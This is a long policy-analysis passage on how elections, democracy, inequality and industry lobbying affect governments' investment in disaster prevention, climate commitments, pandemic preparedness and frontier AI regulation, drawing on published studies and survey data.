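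A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that 80 of 100 mayors are honest and 20 are corrupt, and that half the towns need a flood barrier. Honest mayors build one only where it is needed, while corrupt mayors always build one because they profit from the contract. Honest mayors therefore build 40 barriers and corrupt mayors build 20, so a mayor who builds has a 1 in 3 chance of being corrupt, compared with 1 in 5 for an unknown challenger. Voters who can't tell whether their town needed its barrier should therefore replace the mayor who built it.

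Honest mayors who want to stay in office will then avoid building barriers, even where they are needed. This makes the mayors who still build look even worse. If corrupt mayors also hold back to keep their jobs, nearly all mayors underspend and nearly all win re-election. Voters know their towns have too few barriers, but no single town can solve the problem by voting for whoever builds one.

An honest mayor in this position is pandering, which *Local News and the Electoral Incentive to Invest in Infrastructure* defines as following popular opinion despite judging that it is not in voters' best interests. Teaching voters that flood barriers are worthwhile, the remedy for shortsightedness, would do little here because they already believe it. A trusted auditor who could tell them which barriers were needed would do much more.

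Healy and Malhotra's results fit this model only partly. Voters can easily check whether a relief payment arrived, which would explain why they rewarded direct payments. But the model also implies that voters would punish increases in preparedness spending, and Healy and Malhotra found no clear punishment. This doesn't refute the model, because politicians who expect punishment will avoid the spending that would provoke it.

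### What voters say about prevention

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that the public dislikes prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. When asked to choose in 2021, 69 per cent wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Most Republicans and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

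To test whether these opinions were firm, the researchers showed people nine reasons to favour prevention and ten to favour relief. Support for prioritising prevention averaged 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1 among those who had read only the case for it, and 0.72 among those who had also read the case for relief. The equivalent figures for relief were 0.61 and 0.55. People did not find corruption a particularly convincing reason to prefer relief, which counts somewhat against Gailmard and Patty's explanation.

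The survey also described hypothetical governors who had or had not increased disaster spending, and respondents rewarded spending on prevention more than spending on relief. In real referendums, measures to fund prevention passed as often as other measures. The referendum results are important evidence because voters were deciding how to use public money.

However, referendum voters read the proposal on the ballot paper, and survey respondents read what the governor had done. In an ordinary election, few people know how much the president spent on levees in their county. Gilens and colleagues therefore suggest that voters fail to reward prevention because they do not hear about it. They cite Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), who found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Legislators who believe this have little reason to publicise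 prevention, so voters never get the chance to show that they value it.

People can also support prevention in principle while distrusting particular projects. The survey defined prevention as spending "to prevent a future disaster", so respondents did not have to judge whether a given barrier would work. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short advises officials that a backlash is unlikely if spending is not wasteful, has support from both parties and comes with a clear explanation. But Gailmard and Patty assume that voters can't detect such waste.

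Disasters may provide some of the missing information. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, in *Learning about Voter Rationality*, argue that rational voters may change their minds about a politician after a disaster nobody could have prevented, because it reveals new information. An earthquake, for example, shows whether the mayor enforced the building code. Voters who learn this way can judge prevention only after a disaster has tested it.

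Project Impact, a small federal programme, suggests that officials can make prevention visible earlier. In the late 1990s it gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters together with local businesses and community leaders. Healy and Malhotra found that the change in the Democratic vote share between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 per cent higher in the counties that took part. Officials chose the communities, so other differences between the counties could explain the result.

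### Elected governments that paid early

Some elected governments have imposed costs on voters for benefits decades away. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), the political scientist Alan Jacobs studied pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. A government can pay pensions from current workers' contributions, which is cheap at first but becomes expensive as the population ages, or it can charge more now and build up a fund. Canada chose to build up a fund in 1997, when its federal and provincial governments agreed to raise contributions from about 6 per cent of covered earnings to 9.9 per cent by 2003.

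Jacobs concluded that governments make such investments when three conditions hold. They must be safe enough from electoral defeat to risk annoying voters. They must expect the policy to produce a long-term benefit for society. And they must have the institutional capacity to get the policy past organised groups that want others to pay. Governments can therefore overcome the obstacle of elections, particularly when rival parties share responsibility for the decision and neither can easily campaign against it.

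Jared Finnegan's *Institutions, Climate Change, and the Foundations of Long-Term Policymaking* (2022) applies a similar argument to climate policy in rich democracies. The first institution it examines is proportional representation, under which a party that loses a few per cent of the vote loses about the same share of seats. Under winner-takes-all rules, the party may lose power altogether, so raising the price of petrol is a greater political risk. The second institution is regular bargaining between government, employers and unions, which allows a government to compensate those who bear the costs and gives them some confidence that the deal will last. Finnegan found that climate policy was more stringent in countries that had both.

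His evidence covers few countries, and the ones with both institutions include the Nordic states, which are also rich, equal and unusually trusting, so it is difficult to separate the effects of the institutions from those of these other advantages. Pensions are also an easier case than climate change, because the country that pays for a pension fund keeps all the benefit.

Electoral competition and electoral safety affect different kinds of response. In the Indian evidence on disaster relief, politicians had a reason to help only if the election was competitive, because competition encourages them to do what voters will notice, such as distributing food after a drought. Electoral safety allows a party to do things voters will not notice for years, but does not make it want to, so it can just as easily ignore a risk.

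### Democracy and climate commitments

Whether democracies respond more to global risks than autocracies is a separate question from how elections affect spending. Even if elections discourage prevention, democracies may respond more because campaigners can organise and citizens, who usually have a freer press, can find out what their government has promised to other countries.

*National Institutions and Global Public Goods* (Bättig and Bernauer, 2009) examined 185 countries between 1990 and 2004. More democratic countries showed greater political commitment to dealing with climate change, for example by ratifying treaties early and reporting on their emissions. The relationship between democracy and emissions was ambiguous, partly because emissions fell steeply in the former Soviet Union in the 1990s when the economy collapsed, and rose in many countries that were becoming richer. The result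 is also consistent with democratic governments finding it easier to sign agreements than to make voters pay for them.

Each country sets its own target under the 2015 Paris Agreement, which gave researchers a new way to compare climate promises. Tørstad, Sælen and Bøyum (2020), in *The domestic politics of international climate commitments*, found that more democratic countries and those more vulnerable to climate change made more ambitious pledges. Countries with larger economies or more income from coal made less ambitious pledges.

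Countries are supposed to strengthen their climate pledges every five years. *What determines climate ambition?* examines the first round of updates from 111 parties, counting the European Union as one. It classifies a pledge as enhanced if the new version would produce lower total emissions in 2030 than the old one, and 53 per cent met this test. In its statistical model, the least democratic countries, such as Qatar and Saudi Arabia, had about a 34 per cent chance of enhancing their pledge, compared with 65 per cent for a country with South Africa's democracy score and 71 per cent for the most democratic countries. National income, fossil fuel income, climate finance and exposure to climate hazards made no detectable difference.

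This measure compares each country's pledge with its own earlier one, which avoids one problem with comparing ambition. But it counts a trivial improvement the same as a large one, and a country whose first pledge was very weak could improve it easily. The sample also excludes countries that submitted no update.

The same work found that governments that consulted civil society, such as environmental groups and unions, were more likely to strengthen their pledges. The measure of consultation combines experts' ratings with whether the pledge mentions consulting anyone. A government proud of its target may be more inclined to describe how it prepared the pledge, so the mention could be a result of ambition rather than a cause.

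Case studies based on documents and 11 interviews describe how Brazil and South Africa updated their climate pledges. Under President Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil prepared its 2020 update in private and kept its target of a 43 per cent cut in emissions by 2030. It also raised its estimate of 2005 emissions, the baseline for the cut, so the same percentage allowed more emissions. South Africa set up a commission of officials, businesses, unions, scientists and campaigners to review its draft, and in 2021 lowered the top of its target range by 32 per cent. Interviewees thought the commission helped to overcome resistance from more sceptical ministries.

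The two countries also differed in other ways. Bolsonaro opposed climate action before he shut out the campaigners, so consultation alone might not have changed his target. In South Africa, solar power had become cheap while the state electricity company was failing, and officials hoped that a stronger target would attract foreign money. Because both countries are democracies, the comparison shows how much the choice of leader can matter within a democracy, but not what democracy itself contributes.

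Taken together, the climate studies show that democracy predicts climate promises fairly reliably. None of them establishes that democracy causes governments to promise more, since democracies differ from autocracies in many ways that are hard to measure. Undemocratic governments may also promise less because they care more about being seen to keep their promises.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Index

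The Global Governance Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Index* is the source of the earlier claim that closed autocracies face nearly double the catastrophic risk of liberal democracies. Its 2025/2026 edition scores 163 countries on 109 indicators, grouped into governance, health, economics, gender equality, environment, education, business climate and a mixed category that includes technology and defence.

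The index's definition of low risk therefore includes good governance, such as the rule of law and peaceful transfers of power. Liberal democracies will almost always score well on it, so part of the difference between regimes comes from how the index is built. Other measures have the same problem. Escher (2020) points out in *Globalisation, Domestic Political Institutions, and Climate Commitment and Performance* that the political rights score from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' freedom, includes a question about government corruption. Using that score to show that democracies are less corrupt partly compares corruption with itself.

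However, the governance category cannot account for the whole gap. Suppose the eight categories have equal weight, scores run from 0 to 100, and a democracy and an autocracy both score 40 in every category except governance. Even if the democracy scored 0 for governance risk and the autocracy 100, their averages would be 35 and 47.5, a ratio of about 1.4. For the ratio to be nearly 2, autocracies must also do worse in areas such as health, education and the economy.

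Those categories largely reflect wealth and peace. The five countries with the highest risk are Yemen, Afghanistan, Haiti, South Sudan and Sudan, all poor and violent. Dictatorship may have contributed to their poverty, but war and poverty also make democracy harder to sustain. A fairer test would compare autocracies and democracies with similar incomes and leave governance out of the score.

Another limitation of the index is that it measures how vulnerable a country is to shocks, not what its government has done to prevent them. Norway has one of the lowest vulnerability scores because it is rich and well run, so its score is little evidence that it has done more than others to prevent an engineered pandemic or an AI catastrophe.

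### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic was an unusually direct test of measures of state capacity. In October 2019, months before the virus spread worldwide, the Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first, with 83.5 points out of 100, and the United Kingdom came second. The United States then had one of the highest death rates among rich countries, and the United Kingdom had one of the worst first waves in Europe. New Zealand, ranked 35th, had fewer deaths than normal in 2020.

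*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) compared 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. It found no meaningful association between preparedness indices and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Infections were lower where people trusted their government and one another more, and where the government was less corrupt. The researchers calculated that if these links were causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least the level in Denmark would have reduced infections worldwide by about 40 per cent. For trust in government, the figure was about 13 per cent.

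Part of the mismatch arises because countries with good laboratories detect more cases, and so count more of their deaths, and because rich countries have more old people, who were far more likely to die. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) corrected for both by comparing excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, between populations of similar age structure. They found that countries with higher preparedness scores did have lower mortality. Some of them had helped create the index, which calls for some caution, but the corrections are sensible. The United States still did worse than expected from its score.

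Preparedness indices also measure a government's capacity to respond, which probably helps, but not its political will or the public's cooperation. Laboratories and emergency plans help little if leaders ignore their advisers or people refuse to follow the advice. Geography matters too, because an island like New Zealand can close its borders more easily. Economic inequality may also have contributed to deaths.

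The results for corruption also need care. Escher notes that two widely used measures, from Transparency International and the World Bank, record perceptions of corruption rather than corruption itself. People who distrust their government probably perceive more corruption, so a study may be unable to separate the effects of corruption from those of distrust. Neither measure is well suited to tracking change, because Transparency International's scores are comparable only from 2012 and the World Bank's method assumes that the world average never changes.

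### Electoral horizons and AI

If AI could do serious harm within a few years, a government that ignored the risk might still be in office when the harm occurred. A disaster with a 10 per cent chance of striking each year has a 34 per cent chance of striking within a four-year term, compared with about 4 per cent in the earlier example of a 1 per cent annual risk. Even politicians who cared only about the next election would then have a reason to take precautions.

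Evidence from American disasters suggests that this would solve less of the problem than it appears to. Voters did not reward preparedness even when a president completed it within one term, so delay was probably not the main obstacle. Voters would find a successful AI safety rule even harder to recognise, because they cannot see the accident it prevented. The economic benefits of AI may also arrive within the same term, which would give politicians an equally selfish reason not to slow it down.

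Fear of blame might be a stronger incentive than hope of reward. Healy and Malhotra found no clear sign that voters punished the president's party for disaster damage in their county. But their method removes any effect shared by the whole country in a given election, so it can't show how voters would treat a president after a national catastrophe, which is the more relevant case for advanced AI.

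Gailmard and Patty's model may apply more strongly to AI than to floods, since voters will find safety tests harder to judge than flood barriers. They may reasonably suspect that a strict rule exists to protect large companies from smaller competitors, since some rules might. Independent evaluators could reduce this problem if the public trusted them and if they identified unnecessary rules as well as necessary ones.

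On Jacobs's and Finnegan's account, the United States is badly placed to impose early costs because its elections are close and winner-takes-all, and it has no strong tradition of bargaining between government, employers and unions. The European Union's adoption of the AI Act fits the theory, since its parliament is elected by proportional representation and voters do not directly elect its commission. But the Union also had fewer frontier companies to lose, so this comparison cannot show that institutions made the difference.

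### Whether governments can hire enough expertise

To regulate frontier AI, a government needs people who can tell whether a developer's safety claims are true, and it has to compete with the developers to hire them. Not every regulator needs a doctorate, but governments attract very few of the people who have one in AI. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2023* found that less than 1 per cent of people who completed AI doctorates at North American universities in 2021 went into government, while about 65 per cent went into industry.

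Britain shows that governments can improve their technical capacity in AI if they make an effort. It set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in 2023 with an initial £100 million and recruited researchers from leading AI companies. The institute has advertised technical salaries of up to about £145,000, which is high for the British civil service but well below what the companies pay. By the end of 2024, it had worked with its American counterpart to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

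A small expert team can test a few models, but testing is only part of state capacity. The early tests depended on companies agreeing to provide access, and the institute had no power to stop a release. Enforcing a law also takes inspectors, lawyers and a budget that lasts through a change of government. Few countries could afford to build all this alone, and US states differ widely in how much of this capacity they have. Governments could share the work, since a test result from one country is useful to every other country where the same model is sold.

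The pandemic showed the risk of judging governments by the institutions they have set up. A count of AI safety institutes or reporting systems, like a preparedness index, could give a high score to a country whose experts have no influence when decisions are made. Records of what officials did after a test revealed a problem would be more informative.

### Democracy and acceptance of AI

*Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) compared attitudes to AI in 47 countries, using an online survey of 48,340 adults from late 2024 and early 2025. People in more democratic countries were less accepting of AI and considered it less trustworthy. A five-point rise on a ten-point democracy index was associated with scores about 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on the survey's scales, after adjusting for income, age, education and knowledge of AI. People in more democratic countries also reported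 less trust in AI, meaning willingness to rely on it, but that link was no longer statistically significant after all the adjustments.

The survey took place after AI had begun to spread, so AI might have affected democracy rather than the reverse. Kiss and Rosa-García therefore repeated the analysis with democracy scores from 2017 and found a similar pattern. This makes reverse causation less likely but does not rule out a third factor. Richer countries tend to be more democratic, and their citizens may expect to gain less from a new technology. The adjustment for income only partly addresses this, and 47 countries are too few to support many more adjustments. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

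Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people used to opaque decisions by their rulers may object less to opaque decisions by machines. People under authoritarian governments may also be more careful about criticising a technology their leaders promote. An anonymous online survey reduces this caution but does not remove it.

If the pattern is real, democratic governments face publics that are more sceptical of AI, and so may face more demand for regulation. The study measures acceptance of AI and does not test whether governments respond to that demand with laws or budgets. Acceptance also does not show how important the issue is to people when they vote.

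## Economic inequality

Countries with similar average incomes and political systems can have very different levels of inequality. Income inequality is how unevenly a year's income is spread among a country's people. Wealth concentration is how much of the land, houses, company shares and other assets a few people own. Wealth is usually spread more unevenly than income. The richest tenth of the world's people receive about half of its income but own about three quarters of its wealth. Inequality between countries is the gap between their average incomes, and it can be large even if incomes within each country are fairly equal.

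### The Gini coefficient

Most studies of government responses measure income inequality with the Gini coefficient, which compares everyone's income with everyone else's:

G = (sum of all income gaps) ÷ (2 × n² × average income)

where n is the number of people and the sum counts each pair twice. Suppose five people earn 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 thousand dollars, an average of 40. The gaps between the ten pairs add up to 400, or 800 if each counts twice, so G = 800 ÷ (2 × 25 × 40) = 0.40. If the highest earner's income rises to 150 and nothing else changes, G goes up to 0.48. A score of 0 means that everyone earns the same, and a score close to 1 means that one person in a large population earns everything. Many researchers multiply the result by 100. On that scale, countries range from about 25 in the most equal parts of Europe to about 63 in South Africa.

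Two countries can have the same Gini coefficient even if one has a very rich elite and the other a very poor underclass. Some researchers therefore also use the share of income that goes to the top tenth, or the Palma ratio, which divides that share by the share of the poorest 40 per cent. None of these measures includes wealth, so they can miss a small group whose power comes from what it owns.

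### How inequality could affect a government

Voters who are short of money may want their government to deal with wages and prices before distant risks. Economists often model such preferences through the median voter, who has as many people earning more than her as earning less. Suppose she is one of five people and earns 30, and a rise in the top income lifts the average from 40 to 50. Her income falls from 75 to 60 per cent of the average, though she is no poorer. In a model that the economist Elisabetta Magnani published in 2000, people care less about the environment as their relative income falls, which would lead the median voter to want less environmental spending. But the change also makes public spending cheaper for her, because under a flat-rate income tax her share of the cost of any project falls from 15 to 12 per cent. Inequality therefore reduces environmental spending in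 Magnani's model only if concern for the environment falls by a larger percentage than relative income does.

Kempf and Rossignol (2007), in *Is Inequality Harmful for the Environment in a Growing Economy?*, reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. In their model, voters divide public money between supporting economic growth and reducing pollution. The poorer the median voter is relative to the average, the more she favors growth over reducing pollution.

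Inequality may also matter because it gives some people more political power. The economist James Boyce proposed in 1994 that societies follow a "power-weighted social decision rule", in which each person's gain or loss counts in proportion to their influence. Suppose a factory's pollution benefits its owners by 60 units and harms its neighbours by 100. A government that counted everyone's interests equally would stop the pollution, but if the owners have twice as much influence as the neighbours, their gain counts as 120 and the pollution continues. Boyce predicted that greater inequality of power and wealth would lead to more environmental damage overall.

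Lyle Scruggs objected in 1998 that Boyce's argument assumes rich people want more pollution than poor people, which is often false. If the rich care more about the environment, giving them more influence could lead to stricter rules. The argument is therefore strongest where the richest people own the industry that creates the risk.

Inequality may also make people less willing to share costs, because they suspect that others are avoiding theirs. In 2018 the French government planned to raise fuel taxes, having recently replaced its wealth tax with a narrower tax on property. It dropped the plan after weeks of protests by people who considered the increase unfair. France is not an especially unequal country, so a sense of unfairness may matter more than the Gini coefficient. People in more unequal countries tend to trust each other less, but low trust could instead be a cause of inequality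 if people who trust each other are more willing to pay for a generous welfare state. If inequality reduces trust, it should mainly weaken policies that impose visible costs on ordinary people.

Poor people often live closer to a danger than the officials who decide how to respond. In 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, where about two fifths of residents were poor, began using river water without treating it to prevent corrosion of lead pipes. Officials dismissed complaints for more than a year. Residents then worked with outside scientists to test the water, a local paediatrician published evidence of lead in children's blood, and the city returned to its old supply in October 2015. Unequal exposure made the harm easier to overlook at first, but later mobilised the people affected. Whether such exposure changes policy depends on whether those people can get evidence and organise.

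### Evidence from environmental policy

Cross-country studies have found that higher inequality goes with weaker environmental commitments, stronger ones or neither, depending on the countries and the response.

| Response | Countries and years | Poorer countries with more inequality | Richer countries with more inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra climate effort promised in return for foreign help | 116 countries, 2015 | Promised less, among the poorest | No clear difference |
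| Strictness of environmental rules | 33 countries, 1994–2015 | Weaker rules, up to a Gini of about 46 | No clear difference |
| Number of new climate policies | G20 countries, 1996–2020 | More policies | Fewer policies |
| Public spending on environmental protection | 31 European countries, 1995–2021 | Not studied separately | Lower spending, up to a Gini of about 30 |

*The Political Economy of the Paris Agreement*, by Bel and Teixidó, compares the two climate pledges that 92 countries made for 2030, one using their own resources and a stronger one that depended on foreign money or technology. It defines ambition as the percentage by which the second pledge would reduce emissions below the first. India's emissions would rise by 135 per cent from 2015 without help and by 81 per cent with it, so its score is (235 − 181) ÷ 235, or about 0.23. A country with only one pledge scores zero, however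 large its promised cut, and most high-income countries are in this group. The score therefore measures how much more a country would do with foreign help.

Bel and Teixidó adjusted for income, trade, coal power, urban population and the size of the farming and industrial sectors. Their estimates imply that greater inequality is associated with lower scores in countries where average income is below roughly $7,000 a year, and with higher scores above that. The positive relationship in richer countries could easily be due to chance. Among the 43 poorer countries, adding measures of democracy reduced the estimate for the Gini coefficient by up to a fifth, and in two of three versions it was no longer statistically significant. The results for the Palma ratio and the top tenth's share of income were more robust.

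Bel and Teixidó's estimates for the ambition score are almost identical to those for whether a country made a second pledge (−0.130 and −0.131 for the top tenth's share of income). The results may therefore reflect which governments asked for help more than how far they would go if they got it. Bel and Teixidó suggest that elites in poor countries may protect the polluting businesses they profit from, but they do not claim to have shown that inequality caused weaker pledges.

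Data on the same countries over many years allow a better test. Across 33 countries, mostly OECD members, the more unequal ones had less strict environmental rules, after adjusting for income and press freedom. This relationship disappeared when the analysis compared each country only with itself over time, so countries did not reliably weaken their rules as they became more unequal. But in eight less wealthy countries, including Brazil, China and India, rising inequality was associated with weaker rules.

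In 82 countries over the same years, a Gini coefficient 10 points higher was associated with about $83 less environmental tax revenue per person. This difference was larger in richer countries, whereas the relationship between inequality and strict rules appeared only in less wealthy ones.

*Inequality and the adoption of climate mitigation policies* (Bellanca, Davide and De Cian, 2023) counts the climate policies that G20 countries adopted each year. In the poorer members, higher inequality was associated with more policies. The 2023 summary reports the same pattern for rich members, but a later version of the paper reports that higher inequality was associated with fewer policies there. The later version is more plausible because it fits another early finding, that economic growth was associated with more new policies in equal countries but fewer in very unequal ones. This implies that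 inequality becomes more of an obstacle as a country gets richer.

All eight of the less wealthy countries in the data on strict rules belong to the G20, so higher inequality went with weaker rules but more policies in nearly the same countries. Both findings could be true, since a government can adopt many weak policies. But China and India also became more unequal over much of this period while they built up their climate policies for other reasons. In such a small group, that coincidence could produce the link between inequality and more policies.

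*Inequality and climate change* suggests why the direction of inequality's effect might change with a country's income. In a poor country, concentrated income lets a few people afford green products, which might reduce emissions. In a richer country, a more equal distribution gives the median voter enough money to support strict rules. This argument fits the G20 findings but not those on pledges or strict rules.

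*The impact of income inequality on public environmental expenditure with green consumerism* (Cassin, Melindi-Ghidi and Prieur, 2023) found that governments in Europe spent less on environmental protection after periods of higher inequality. At a Gini coefficient of 25, a one-point increase was associated with about 4 per cent less spending, or roughly €8 per person at the average spending of €188 per person. At 28, the difference was less than 2 per cent, and above about 30 there was no clear relationship. The analysis adjusted for income and for permanent differences between countries, but not for changes in democracy, which probably matter less in Europe than elsewhere.

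Cassin and colleagues suggest that people who can afford organic food or electric cars see these purchases as their contribution to the environment and want the government to spend less on it. Countries where people bought more organic food did spend less, but the relationship was not significant under a stricter statistical test. Much of the spending went on waste, water and local pollution, where the country that pays receives most of the benefit, so the study is only indirect evidence about global risks.

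Two older studies of rich countries had broadly similar results. Magnani found that more unequal OECD members spent less on environmental research in the 1980s, though this did not hold in every version of her analysis. Vona and Patriarca found in 2011 that inequality slowed the spread of environmental innovations in high-income countries.

There is more research on inequality and emissions, but emissions are a poor measure of a government's commitment. *The Climate Cost of Inequality* (Flechtner and Middelanis, 2025) found that reducing inequality within a country tends to raise emissions modestly, especially in low- and middle-income countries. Families that escape poverty use more energy whatever their government has promised. The paper also found, however, that households at the same income level produced more emissions in more unequal countries. Policy can also change without affecting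 pollution. In the model in *Why oppose stringent environmental policies in a growing sustainable economy?* (Hamaguchi, 2026), growing inequality leads the median voter to support lower environmental taxes, but pollution stays the same because other effects cancel out the change.

### Inequality and pandemics

Inequality can make a pandemic deadlier even if it doesn't affect what the government does. People in crowded homes infect each other more easily, and those without sick pay may go to work while ill.

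*Breaking the Inequality-Pandemic Cycle*, the 2025 report of the Global Council on Inequality, AIDS and Pandemics, argues that inequality makes pandemics more likely, deadlier and longer, and that pandemics then increase inequality. The United Nations AIDS programme convened the council, whose leaders include the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the epidemiologist Michael Marmot. The report's cross-country data link higher income inequality with more HIV infections, AIDS deaths and COVID-19 deaths. The report also describes differences within countries, such as higher COVID-19 death rates among people in overcrowded homes in England and among people with little schooling in Brazil.

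These data all describe outcomes. The differences within countries are more convincing because the people compared lived under the same national government. The comparison between countries is less reliable for HIV because several of the world's most unequal countries are in southern Africa, where HIV is also most common. The region's history of migrant labour separated workers from their families and contributed to both inequality and HIV, so inequality itself may not explain all of the correlation.

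Bad outcomes are weak evidence of low government commitment. The United States had a high COVID-19 death rate and is more unequal than most rich countries, yet its government spent or gave up revenue worth about a quarter of a year's national income on emergency measures, one of the largest responses anywhere. It also funded vaccine development on a huge scale. Most of this was relief after the harm had begun, so it is weak evidence of whether inequality had discouraged preparation. There is no direct test of whether more unequal countries spend less on pandemic preparedness.

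South Africa's response to AIDS supports the idea that unequal exposure can mobilise people. In the early 2000s its president questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, and his government restricted a drug that helps stop mothers passing the virus to their babies. The Treatment Action Campaign, which included many poor people living with HIV, organised protests and sued the government. In 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the government to provide the drug more widely, and South Africa later built the world's largest HIV treatment programme. The campaign succeeded in one of the most unequal countries in the world, but it could turn to independent courts, and the illness had already affected millions of people.

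There is stronger evidence that inequality between countries influenced commitments during COVID-19. By mid-February 2021, ten countries had given 75 per cent of all vaccinations. Rich governments had made large commitments to their own citizens and much smaller ones to everyone else. In October 2020, India and South Africa proposed suspending patents and other intellectual property rights on COVID-19 products. World Trade Organization members took until June 2022 to reach an agreement, which was narrower and covered only vaccines.

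Economic inequality between countries also made the 2025 pandemic treaty harder to negotiate. Poorer countries did not want to share samples of dangerous microbes if companies would use them to make vaccines that only rich countries could buy. Under the treaty, participating manufacturers would offer the World Health Organization 20 per cent of their production during a pandemic, at least half of it free. But when governments adopted the treaty, they had yet to negotiate the annex that would contain the detailed rules.

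Debt can also stop a poor government from preparing even if it wants to. The Global Council recommends suspending repayments for countries in financial distress. This would leave them more money for health systems, but it would not make a reluctant government spend it that way.

### Who gains and who loses from AI

Much of the profit from frontier AI will go to the founders and investors of a few companies. The richest tenth of American households also own close to nine tenths of the shares that households hold. Boyce's argument applies well where these owners make money from an AI product and other people bear the harm, for example if a data centre raises a town's electricity bills. Lobbying by AI companies is one way owners could turn wealth into influence.

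The argument applies less well to a global catastrophe, because the owners would suffer too. A factory owner can live far from the factory, but nobody can move away from an AI system that has escaped human control worldwide. Owners therefore have a selfish reason to want precautions, unless they think the danger is small or expect a competitor to build the same system anyway.

In Kempf and Rossignol's model, a poorer median voter opposes environmental protection because growth would raise her income. AI could reverse this prediction if it mainly increases profits and threatens her wages, because that would give her reason to want slower development. Inequality would then increase demand for restrictions on AI, although voters might ask for job protection rather than safety tests for frontier models.

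AI also threatens different workers than earlier automation did. The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI will affect about 60 per cent of jobs in rich countries and 26 per cent in low-income ones, partly because rich countries have more office work. Some affected workers will become more productive rather than lose their jobs. But lawyers, programmers and journalists have more political influence than most factory workers did, so governments may respond sooner if these groups lose work. American screenwriters won limits on how studios could use AI after striking for almost five months in 2023, though from their employers rather than a government. Call-centre workers in poorer countries may find it much harder to get employers or governments to act.

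Countries that use frontier AI but do not build it often have different priorities from those that build it. In July 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, sponsored by more than 140 states, on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. This suggests that many governments worry about being left behind, although a non-binding resolution commits its sponsors to little. Any global AI treaty may have to offer developing countries technology or money. The ozone negotiations give some reason for optimism, because China and India joined the Montreal Protocol only after its members created a fund for developing countries in 1990. However, a first agreement to restrict frontier development would need only the few countries that build these systems, so poorer countries would have less bargaining power than they had in the ozone negotiations.

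Nobody has directly tested whether inequality makes governments more or less likely to regulate frontier AI. Research on AI bills in American states has looked at income and poverty rather than inequality. Tracking countries over time would also be difficult for now, because a country's Gini coefficient seldom changes by more than a point or two in a few years. That leaves comparisons between countries, the method that gave a misleading answer about strict environmental rules. A better test might be whether members of a single legislature become more likely to support AI regulation after AI displaces workers in their districts. This would test the effect of uneven job losses, but not of concentrated ownership or inequality between countries.

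## Industry opposition and rivalry between states

Frontier AI companies have few owners, and strict regulation could cost each of them a great deal. Far more people would benefit from safety rules, but most would never notice. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why the smaller group in such a conflict often gets its way. Governments have a similar problem with one another, since a country that takes precautions against a global risk pays for them while other countries share the benefit or use the time to get ahead.

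### Why small groups can defeat large ones

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a safety rule would cost ten AI companies $100 million each and be worth $10 to each of 300 million people. The total benefit would be $3 billion, three times the cost. But each company would lose $100 million, while each citizen would gain too little to justify spending an evening reading the bill. A citizen who campaigned for the rule would also get the same $10 as one who didn't.

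The companies can free-ride on each other too, because defeating the rule helps all ten, whoever pays the lobbyists. But if a $20 million campaign would probably succeed, any one of them could pay for it alone and still make a large net gain. Olson called a group like this "privileged". To match that campaign, two million citizens would each have to contribute the full $10 they hoped to gain. Olson argued that large groups organise mainly by compelling people to contribute, as some unions do, or by offering benefits that only members receive, such as cheap insurance.

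This explains which side will be better organised, but that side can still lose. Environmental groups have millions of members, even though members get little in return beyond a magazine. A rich donor can pay for a campaign on behalf of people who would never organise themselves, and politicians can win votes by confronting an unpopular industry. Industries can also split, as the chemical industry did when DuPont backed limits on CFCs.

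### Recession, fossil fuels and weak climate pledges

If concentrated interests weaken climate policy, countries that depend on fossil fuels would be expected to pledge less. One qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) tested this on the first pledges that 32 countries made under the Paris Agreement. It classed pledges consistent with more than 4 °C of warming as fully insufficient and those consistent with 2 °C as adequate, with two categories in between. The five conditions were weak or negative economic growth, democracy, human development (a measure of income, health and education), the share of fossil fuels in energy use, and vulnerability to climate change.

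Three pairs of conditions could explain the weak pledges, but no single condition could. Heavy fossil fuel use combined with high human development covered ten countries, including Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United States. Heavy fossil fuel use combined with a recession covered seven, including Argentina, South Africa and Ukraine. Recession combined with low human development covered only two. None of the pairs included democracy or vulnerability, although Tørstad and colleagues had found that both were associated with more ambitious pledges.

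The analysis gives little support to lobbying by fossil-fuel producers as an explanation. It measures dependence by how much fossil fuel a country uses, and adding the contribution of fossil fuels to national income explained nothing further. A country that runs on imported fuel faces a high cost of switching even if no producer lobbies its government. Singapore, for example, has no oil or gas fields, though it does have a large refining industry. However, the 2026 climate model described earlier uses income from oil, gas and coal to predict pledges, so the influence of producers remains unsettled.

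Some combinations of conditions have no cases, as often happens in a QCA, and the analysis reports the version of its results that fills these gaps with simplifying assumptions. The results held up in twelve alternative tests, but they only identify predictors. Interviews or documents would be needed to establish whether ministers weakened a pledge because of a recession.

No country yet depends on frontier AI as heavily as it depends on fuel. If hospitals, banks and public offices come to rely on it, many users will have reason to join its developers in opposing restrictions. Just Security cites David Collingridge's observation that a new technology is easy to control early on, when too little is known about its harms to justify control, and hard to control once the harms are clear. A recession could make governments even more reluctant to restrict AI, especially if it were one of the few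 industries still growing.

### Money in American AI politics

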